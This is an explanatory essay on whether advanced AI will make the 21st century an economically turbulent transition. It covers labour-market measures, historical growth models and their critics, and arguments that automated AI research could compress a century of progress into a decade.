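# Will the 21st century be a turbulent transition driven by automation and advanced AI? The arguments and the forecasts

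## What the claim says and how disruption is measured

The claim that the 21st century will be a turbulent transition is a prediction about the economic effects of artificial intelligence. In the predicted scenario, companies build advanced AI this century, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Businesses then hand a large share of that work to machines within years rather than generations, and output, jobs and incomes change faster than anyone alive has seen. Schools, labour markets, laws and governments adapt more slowly. The transition lasts from the first wide use of AI until the economy and its institutions have adjusted, and it brings more upheaval than the decades before or after it.

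People with different backgrounds hold some version of this claim. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, makes a sweeping version of it in *The "most important century" blog post series*. The *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, written by economists to open a volume of papers from a September 2025 conference at Stanford, describes the move to cheap and abundant machine intelligence as perhaps the most significant economic transformation so far.

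The claim has four parts, and any of them could turn out false while others hold:

1. Advanced AI arrives this century.
2. It changes the economy quickly.
3. People and institutions adjust more slowly than the economy changes.
4. These decades are therefore more disrupted than the ones before and after.

Whether advanced AI arrives depends a good deal on how it is defined. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a demanding definition, which requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. It also quotes Karnofsky's 2016 definition of "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition is awkward here because anyone who predicts transformative AI in this sense has already predicted the upheaval. Defining advanced AI by what it can do separates its arrival from its effects.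 This distinction matters because some researchers think general AI already exists, and the economy has plainly not been through anything like an industrial revolution since its supposed arrival.

Economists disagree unusually widely about how fast AI will change the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares a projection by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, with scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. Sceptics can also point to the recent past. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that much of the research on AI and productivity grew out of attempts to explain a decades-long slowdown, and cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

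Slow adjustment is distinct from fast change, which could be fairly painless with quick retraining, plentiful new jobs and decent insurance. Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal doubt that these conditions hold now. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his technology blog, they describe institutions, organisations and skills as "struggling to keep pace". This is a judgement, not a measurement, and the paper it comes from, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), lists "transition dynamics" among nine big problems that economists still have to work on. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), rapid technological change has a neutral effect on employment in the long run in standard models, but its effect is undetermined in the short run, the period that the argument about turbulence concerns.

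(Speed and adjustment also affect each other. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, listed slow diffusion, unwritten know-how, distrust and regulation as temporary barriers to replacing workers. Each of them slows the economic change, and each also buys time for everybody else.)

The claim also involves a comparison with other decades, which people tend to skip. The first half of the 20th century contained two world wars and the Great Depression, so "more disrupted than before" is a demanding standard. Disruption must also be lower after the transition, so change that keeps speeding up and never settles would not count as one, though it may be worse.

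The claim is true only if all four parts are true, so someone moderately confident in each part should be less confident in the whole. If they give each part a 70% chance, assuming the earlier parts are true, they should give the whole claim about a 24% chance.

### Tasks, automation and augmentation

Economists who study automation mostly analyze tasks rather than jobs. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) add a smaller unit, the instance, which is a single performance of a task, such as reviewing one particular contract. They need this unit because AI spreads instance by instance, so one law firm may use it to review contracts while another does not.

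Automation means a machine does a task without a worker, while augmentation means a machine helps a worker do it. In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose institute published the working paper, illustrates the difference with a nurse's day. AI may come to chart patients' vital signs or order the ward's supplies by itself, which is automation. It helps the nurse draft discharge instructions and plan the shift, which is augmentation. It cannot bathe a patient, and it creates new work, such as checking how well an AI system triages new arrivals. The nurse can therefore lose several tasks and keep her job, so the number of tasks AI could do does not show how many jobs are about to disappear.

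Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affects 14% of the work in the US economy, with 22% affected in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and 1% in all others. The estimate is based on records of Claude use in late 2025 and counts merely assistive use as half, so it only approximates AI use in general and is probably low. Most instances of the affected work are still done without AI. About 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but only on a few of their tasks and only some of the time, so the economists assume that AI is involved in 10% of the instances it could affect. On that assumption, AI is involved in 1.4% of all task instances in the economy (10% of 14%), and roughly half of that use looks like automation.

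If those numbers are even close, the transition has barely begun, and today's economic statistics are a baseline more than a test.

### The economic measures and their current values

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces, and economists adjust it for inflation when they measure growth. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year; growth in those three months was 1.1%. One strong quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Korinek and colleagues use 2% a year as the growth to expect without AI.

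Output can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same work and equipment. Total factor productivity measures only the last of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined. In 2025, American private businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more with 1.7% more inputs, and productivity rose 0.8% after rounding. The average since 1987 is 0.9% a year. Economists look first at this measure for the effects of a new technology, though it also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources from worse uses to better ones. It can miss disruption entirely, because a machine that does a clerk's work for slightly less than the clerk's wage puts the clerk out of a job but hardly raises productivity.

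The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. At least three values for it appear in this debate. Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, which they call the conventional value for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures pay against the output of private business outside farming. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the Bureau's figure for that quarter as 53.0%, a record low in a series that starts in 1947. (The Bureau had earlier published 52.8% for the second quarter in its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), but it revises these numbers often.) Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) measures pay and benefits against the income of the whole economy. Because these figures have different denominators, the gap between 60% and 53% is not evidence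 of a decline, though a fall of that size within one series would be large.

The two measures of people without work need to be read together. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job, is available for one and has looked for one in the past four weeks. The labour force participation rate is the share of the population aged 16 and over that either has a job or is looking for one. The official count leaves out people in the armed forces and in institutions such as prisons. International Business Times UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reported unemployment of 4.0% and participation of 61.8% in November 2026.

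The same month shows why one needs both. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% while the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. Economists pointed to retirements and tighter immigration as possible reasons. A worker who loses a job to a machine and stops looking for another also drops out of the unemployment rate. In November, 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job; adding them to the unemployed would put the rate at about 7%. Korinek and colleagues note that when occupations shrank in the past, much of the adjustment came through people entering and leaving the labour force. The unemployment rate could therefore miss much of the damage from a wave of automation.

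### Yardsticks from the past

The growth and unemployment rates in AI forecasts mean little without historical comparisons. Growth near 2% a year is ordinary for the United States today, while growth near 4% was typical of the boom between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, private business outside farming again grew 4.0% a year in the 1990s, then 2.1% a year from 2007 to 2019. Neither period of fast growth is remembered for mass unemployment, so a doubling of the growth rate is not in itself a sign of turmoil.

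The usual yardstick for unemployment is the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when the rate averaged just under 10% over 2010 and didn't return to 5% until late 2015. During the pandemic, it rose to almost 15% in April 2020 but was below 7% by December. In the Great Depression it reached around 25%. The pandemic peak was higher than the one after 2008 but much shorter, so a forecast needs to give both a peak and a duration to show how severe a disruption would be.

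Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at a steady rate *r* doubles in time *t* when (1 + *r*)^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*). For small rates, this is close to 0.69 / *r*. Rounding up gives the rule of thumb that the doubling time is about 70 divided by the growth rate in per cent.

| Growth per year | 70 divided by the rate | Exact doubling time | Size after ten years |
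|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 35.0 years | 1.2 times |
| 4% | 17.5 years | 17.7 years | 1.5 times |
| 15% | 4.7 years | 5.0 years | 4.0 times |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

The rule slightly underestimates doubling times at high growth rates, but not by enough to matter. US growth reaches 15% in the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and economists usually call growth explosive once the world economy grows by 30% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles about once in a forty-year working life, while one growing at 30% would double fifteen times.

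### Large change and turbulent change

A change can be very large without being turbulent. The labour share, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is a recent example. It was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), and still 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). It has since fallen to 53.0%. That drop of about 11 percentage points amounts to a great deal of money, but the share fell by an average of about 0.4 points a year.

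An economy growing at 2% a year becomes almost five times as large in eighty years, and people have lived through roughly that much growth without thinking of it as a rupture. To grow as much in eight years, the economy would have to grow by about 22% a year. Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* compares similar scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives in five years or in twenty, with a baseline of gradual automation.

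How fast an occupation shrinks affects how many workers are forced out, even when the total number of jobs lost is the same. Suppose an occupation has a million workers and will lose half its jobs. Careers last forty years and ages are evenly spread, so about 25,000 people retire each year. If the decline takes eighty years, the occupation loses 6,250 jobs a year, far fewer than the number of retirements, so it can keep hiring young people and nobody has to lose a job. If the decline takes eight years, the occupation loses 62,500 jobs a year. Only 200,000 people retire in that time, so even with a complete hiring freeze, the other 300,000 must leave in mid-career.

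The American labour market routinely handles large flows of workers. In September 2026, employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, according to The Tribune. But most people who find work find it in a similar occupation. In the 2010 to 2019 survey data that Korinek and colleagues use, only 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found a job found it outside those occupations. Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if large numbers of accountants had to become electricians.

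Training has a similar problem with time. A student who starts a four-year degree at the beginning of an eighty-year change can work a full career before the change is much past halfway. If the same change takes eight years, she graduates when it is half over, with skills her teachers chose before it started.

However, the eight-year economy is also five times richer by the end, so it can afford retraining, pensions and income support that the slow one could not pay for until much later. Money would probably not be the constraint, but somebody would still have to design the programmes, pass them and get them running. The US Congress works in two-year terms, so an eight-year change would give it four terms to try programmes and amend those that fail, compared with forty for an eighty-year change.

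## The argument from the history of economic growth

One argument for expecting upheaval this century starts from economic history and brings in AI only at the end. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, which is very fast compared with the last several thousand years, though it seems normal because it has lasted for as long as anyone can remember. Growth can't continue at this pace for many thousands of years more. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky therefore concludes that the economy must eventually speed up again until it reaches physical limits, slow down until it stops growing, or collapse in some catastrophe.

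The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years each doubling of world output took, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong put together:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling time in the table fell from a thousand years to fifteen, then stopped falling about fifty years ago. With a constant growth rate, it would be the same in every row. Supporters of the argument stress the long fall, while critics point to the last fifty years and the poor quality of the early numbers.

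### Why growth at today's rate must end

If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Karnofsky takes the highest estimate he can find for the mass of the Milky Way, assumes that all of it is hydrogen, and gets 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. This overstates the count, because hydrogen is the lightest atom. Even so, each atom would have to support five or six economies the size of today's world economy. Atoms outside the galaxy would be out of reach, because its edge is much further away than light travels in 8,200 years.

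In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky reports that some readers replied that creativity could keep improving life without using more and more material. That's a fair point about what output measures, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But even if each atom could support a trillion times more value than the calculation allows, growth at 2% would use up the extra room in only about 1,400 years. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who disputes much of what people build on this calculation, runs 2% growth forward for 10,000 years in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) and also finds the result implausible.

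So growth at today's rate will end within 82 centuries, but the calculation doesn't show when. If that limit were all anyone knew, the chance that the end begins this century would be a little over 1%. A gradual slowdown over several millennia, without any turbulence, would also be consistent with the calculation. Karnofsky concludes only that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time.

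If growth accelerated, the economy could reach the limits much sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. The argument that this century will be turbulent therefore depends on whether past acceleration gives any reason to expect more.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three such periods, or "modes". Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied output by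 a few hundred.

If the pattern holds, the next growth mode should begin soon. World output rose about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so one or two more doublings would bring the industrial mode's growth to the few hundredfold expected before a new mode begins. In the next mode, output would double within weeks. Hanson estimated a doubling time of roughly two weeks or less in the 2000 paper.

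A number like that is hard to interpret. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. The estimate is also unstable. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time, and a four-year doubling time means growth of only 19% a year. The estimate varies so much because three growth modes have only two transitions between them, and two examples reveal little about the size or timing of a third. In his abstract, Hanson makes the inference only "weakly". These problems don't undermine the qualitative point that growth has jumped before, by a very large factor, to a rate that would have seemed absurd to people living under the old one.

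### Roodman's curve and the mathematics of explosion

David Roodman, working at Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky co-founded, modeled economic growth as a single accelerating curve instead. The curve is based on a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Everyone can use the same idea at once, whereas two farmers can't both plough with the same ox.

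Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people reinvest enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Reinvestment is four times as large in the next generation, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, and it grows by a larger factor in each generation after that.

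A short equation captures this. Let *Y* be output, and let its increase per year be

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1 + *b*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, *g* = *aY*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant. If *b* is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger; at *b* = 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. Integrating the equation from today's output *Y*₀ gives

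*Y*^(−*b*) = *Y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at *t* = *Y*₀^(−*b*) / (*ab*). At that moment *Y* is infinite. Since today's growth rate *g*₀ equals *aY*₀^*b*, the waiting time simplifies to

*t* = 1 / (*b* × *g*₀)

With growth of 2% and *b* = 0.5, that is 1 / (0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. Here is the path in between:

| Years from now | Growth rate | Output (today = 1) | Output at a steady 2% |
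|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 | 4.9 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6 |
| 98 | 100% | 2,500 | 7 |

After fifty years, growth has only reached the pace of the American postwar boom. It passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, only in the last seven years. So a world on this path could look fairly ordinary for most of the way.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds depreciation and random shocks to the equation and fits it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The best estimate of *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the historical record falls between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, a good fit for a model with four parameters. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of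 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

(Nobody should read that last figure as a real probability. It assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, and almost all of the real uncertainty is about that.)

Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation no longer works at that point. The equation unrealistically assumes that reinvestment is continuous and that new ideas spread instantly. Adding delays removes the infinity but still leaves output that is enormous by today's standards. The basic equation also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman ran a version in which growth depletes them, output rose sharply and then fell to nearly nothing. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse. That fits Karnofsky's list of futures better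 than a forecast of plenty, and it is little help in predicting what 2047 will be like.

### How good are the ancient data?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examines the claim, from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Garfinkel finds the early data unconvincing. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

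Roodman's early data have the same problem. His ancient population figures are guesses from the same atlas that Kremer used. For income, he assumes $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps between later estimates by assuming that income rose with population.

Even taken at face value, the early population data are consistent with steady growth. Garfinkel fitted a curve to the data up to 1700 and got a range for *b* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady growth. He thinks a one-off transition around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as a smooth curve. He would be surprised if a single equation fit forager, farming and industrial societies, which he thinks grew in very different ways.

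In a reply to Garfinkel's post, AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that population growth must have sped up at some point. The standard figures show population growing about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have multiplied 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much. But he concedes that this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between the year 1 and 1700, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is quite believable, and this evidence for acceleration mostly disappears.

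Christiano still prefers the smooth curve, because a series of separate modes has more adjustable parameters and fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also look gradual. He adds that maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted the Old World's population after 1500, and that such a boost may never happen again.

The first of Roodman's two replies is a robustness check. When he shrank the most ancient output figures to about a third of their original values, with smaller cuts for later ones, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he inflated them by the same factors, it moved to 2043. This addresses the worry that the early figures are all too high or all too low, but not Garfinkel's worry that they have the wrong shape.

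Roodman's second reply, posted under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is better. He points out that Kremer's exact proportionality (*b* = 1) doesn't matter much, because any *b* above zero eventually leads to an explosion. He also grants that growth may have come in bursts. In his own tests, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the earlier data predict, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, so the industrial revolution does look like a break. But Hanson's modes are bursts, and they also point to much faster growth. Karnofsky makes the same argument in *A note on historical economic growth*, though he admits that the modes need not follow a pattern and that his case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve.

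Both readings allow another acceleration, but only the smooth curve implies when it would happen, and the data behind that curve are poor. Roodman himself gives significant weight to the possibility that all the bursts are in the past.

### The slowdown and falling birth rates

The recent data are much better than the ancient data, but they weaken the argument. Growth has been below the model's predictions since about 1960. When Roodman fitted the model to his preferred series only up to 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047. The forecast deserves some suspicion because nineteen more years of data delayed the predicted date by sixteen years.

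World output was growing much more slowly in 2019 than the curve implied. Leaving aside depreciation and random shocks, the waiting-time formula with *b* = 0.55 predicts an explosion 28 years after 2019 only if growth that year was about 6.5%. World output had doubled since 2000, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a date in the late 2060s, and this still assumes that growth starts accelerating again immediately.

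In a rival account, productivity doesn't grow exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. A yearly gain of one unit is 2% growth when the level is 50 but only 1% when it is 100, so the growth rate falls as the level rises. This explains a slowdown in rich countries without any change of regime. But the account also includes sudden shifts, since Philippon finds that the yearly gain itself stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

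The most important change is probably the fall in birth rates. The feedback loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, which no longer happens. Worldwide, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, three weeks ago. They chose the exact day as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, eight years after they published, and had halved by 2020.

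Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, extends this argument in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2020), which MacAskill cites for the prospect that growth could slow or even turn negative by the end of the century. If ideas come from people, a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer of them, so present trends would naturally lead to stagnation. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year for ever. All the research they ever do would equal what today's number of researchers would do in 100 years. Knowledge would then approach a ceiling, and living standards would stop rising.

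However, falling birth rates also give the argument its best defence. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that for most of 10,000 years, richer societies had more people, so the loop ran and growth accelerated. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and income per head in the leading economies grew at a steady rate for 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas get harder to find, a growing population is needed just to keep growth constant, so it's no surprise that growth hasn't risen since 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates again if higher output once more increases the number of minds at work, and AI that does research could have that effect.

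I find this defence convincing as far as it goes, but it gives up a lot.

The historical curve now predicts an explosion only if something replaces the missing people, and data from 5000 BCE cannot settle whether AI will do that.

### Is this century suspiciously special?

MacAskill's objection would apply even if the data were perfect. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill makes this precise as the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly. He then considers the claim's prior probability, meaning its probability before looking at any specific evidence.

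If humanity has a long future, with a hundred trillion people still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10 million times more likely if the person is in that group than if not. A good medical trial with a just-significant result supplies a factor of about 3. MacAskill thinks that anyone who seems to have found such strong evidence has more likely made a mistake, much as someone who deals a shuffled pack in perfect order should suspect it wasn't shuffled properly. People also overrate the importance of their own times. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the Qin court, who called the chance to unify China the "one moment in 10,000 ages".

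The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the calculation assumes a long future, though many people think this century matters because humanity might not survive it. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) shows that the right prior averages over possible futures, including short ones. A 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last would alone make the prior at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above the lowest figure MacAskill gives.

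Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but denies that transformative AI within a few decades is as extraordinary as it sounds. He argues that this century's growth rate is already known to be among the highest there can ever be, so we shouldn't expect the century to be as dull as one picked at random from a very long future.

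MacAskill concedes much of this. He calls rapid growth the strongest argument against his view, and accepts that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the present 10,000 years. But he points out that 10,000 years contain a hundred centuries. If the 10% is spread evenly among them, this century starts at 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 110, which is a lot to expect from informal arguments about AI, but far less than 10 million.

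The objection is weaker against the claim that the century will be turbulent. A century can be turbulent without being the most influential in history, as the 19th century was for many weavers, and an AI revolution as large as the industrial one could be followed by several larger ones. The relevant prior is how often growth accelerates sharply, which depends on whether time is measured in years or in economic growth. Two great accelerations in about 12,000 years imply a chance of less than 2% per century. But Christiano suggests counting by doublings of output, since change happens faster when the economy grows faster. Roodman's series contains between 15 and 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE, or about one acceleration for every eight doublings. A century of 2% growth contains almost three doublings, which gives around a 30% chance of another acceleration.

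Christiano adds that decades of slowing growth should raise the odds of stagnation, so 30% is probably too high an estimate from history alone. Two past accelerations are too few to support a more precise estimate. They show that another this century is plausible, but they don't make it the default expectation.

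## How automated research could compress decades of change

AI could replace the missing people in the growth loop by doing research. Training a capable model is expensive, but once it exists, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. If the model can do a researcher's work, buying more chips adds researchers, and so does finding a way to run the model on fewer chips. Both can be done faster than raising and educating a scientist, which takes about twenty-five years.

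The feedback loop is tightest in AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective workforce of AI researchers. That workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it again. People call a runaway version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Engineers have long relied on a similar loop, using computers to design better computer chips, but people still did much of the work, and there were only so many chip designers.

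### The idea-production equation

Economists often describe the link between research and technology with a short equation:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology and *R* is the amount of research going on, counted in researchers of equal ability. (A constant that sets the units belongs in front, but it makes no difference to the argument.)

The exponent λ (lambda) captures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress a year. If it is 0.5, they produce only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) captures how much harder new ideas get to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate a fixed group of researchers can achieve.

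Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β at about 3.1 for the US economy as a whole, assuming λ is 1. A β that high means research productivity falls steeply as technology advances. Technology grows at a constant rate only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. With these values, research effort that grows by 4% a year keeps technology growing by only about 1.3% a year.

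Now suppose machines do the research, and each improvement in technology adds to the machine workforce in the same proportion. Then *R* rises in step with *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as technology improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, even though the number of machine researchers keeps rising. The table starts each case at 2% a year, with λ equal to 1:

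| β | Growth at the start | After technology doubles | After it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2.8% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

With the economy-wide estimate of β, automated research would produce a burst of progress that then fades. To keep growth accelerating, research input would have to rise by more than 3.1% for every 1% improvement in technology, and the loop falls well short of that.

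### Software, chips and capital

It might well rise that fast, because better technology can add machine researchers in several ways at once.

One reason to think so is that AI software seems to respond to research much better than the economy as a whole does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite estimates from several areas of software that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. With λ at 1, that means β is below 1. They give roughly even odds that a loop running through software alone would keep accelerating. The acceleration would have to stop eventually, but perhaps not soon, because by some measures language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

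Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth can also produce it together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedbacks outweigh the diminishing returns.

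A made-up example shows how these feedback loops combine. Suppose doubling AI research effort makes software 1.6 times as efficient and chips 1.15 times as fast. Neither gain is a doubling, so neither loop could sustain itself on its own. But if the extra output also pays for 1.15 times as many chips, research effort grows by a factor of 1.6 × 1.15 × 1.15, or about 2.1, and the next round starts from a larger gain than the last.

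Davidson and colleagues simulated this with numbers based on recent AI trends, assuming that software research was fully automated and research in other sectors was only 5% automated. The model reached a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. As with Roodman's curve, the infinity mostly shows where the equations stop being usable. The 5% is striking because most people would expect a runaway economy to need far more automation outside the software industry. But full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, and they call the simulation simple.

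Accumulating capital can offset even a β of 3.1 if machines do all the work of production as well as research. Output is then *A* × *K*, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including the robots that build other robots. If people reinvest a fixed share *s* of output, the stock grows at a rate of *s* × *A*, without being slowed by a shortage of workers. Research receives a share of output, so it grows at least as fast as the stock of machines. Technology therefore improves roughly a third as fast as the stock grows, and each improvement makes the stock grow faster.

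If the stock of machines starts out growing by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear, technology doubles in about 15 years, then again in another 8 years and again in another 4.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a survey of growth models. Full automation of production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could build more machines. Automated research would speed this up but might not be enough to cause it alone. In their framework, labour's share of income falls sharply, but wages could rise or fall because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total.

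The models that most reliably produce explosive growth require robots, so AI that can do only cognitive work may not be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so an industrial expansion using robots would start fairly gradually.

In a 2023 review of the arguments for and against explosive growth, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of it happening by 2100 at roughly 50%, given AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They were unsure how quickly businesses would automate and how much inputs that take time to build up, such as energy and capital, would hold growth back. Because the estimate assumes such AI exists, someone who sees a 70% chance of it arriving in time would put the overall odds nearer 35%, unless they expect explosive growth without it.

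### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument does not assume runaway growth. They ask how much technological progress would follow if research effort grew very fast for ten years, and conclude that a century's worth is more likely than not, provided developers keep scaling up AI without collectively agreeing to slow down.

The estimate begins with how fast the supply of AI work is growing. Since 2010, the computing power used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year. (The trend for 2022 to 2024 is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.) Better algorithms also cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. Together, these trends multiply effective training compute by more than ten each year.

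The cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025, a better model cost about four cents. The stock of chips for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

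*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the AI research workforce as growing at least 600 times faster than the human one, based on dividing an annual growth rate of 2,400% by one of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, since the AI workforce doubles about every two and a half months and the human one about every 18 years, but this is still more than enough to support the argument.

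AI won't speed up research much while it can do only a small part of a researcher's job. The decade of compressed change starts when AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires, and as much of it as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this likely within two decades and possible well within one.

How much must research effort grow after that? If λ is 1, the idea-production equation has a convenient property. The level of technology depends only on how much research has ever taken place, whatever the timing. Human research growing by 4% a year for a century adds up to about 1,260 times this year's amount. To fit all that into ten years, research effort has to grow about 850-fold over the decade, or a little less than one doubling a year. (The value of β drops out, because both the fast decade and the slow century have to climb the same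 hill.)

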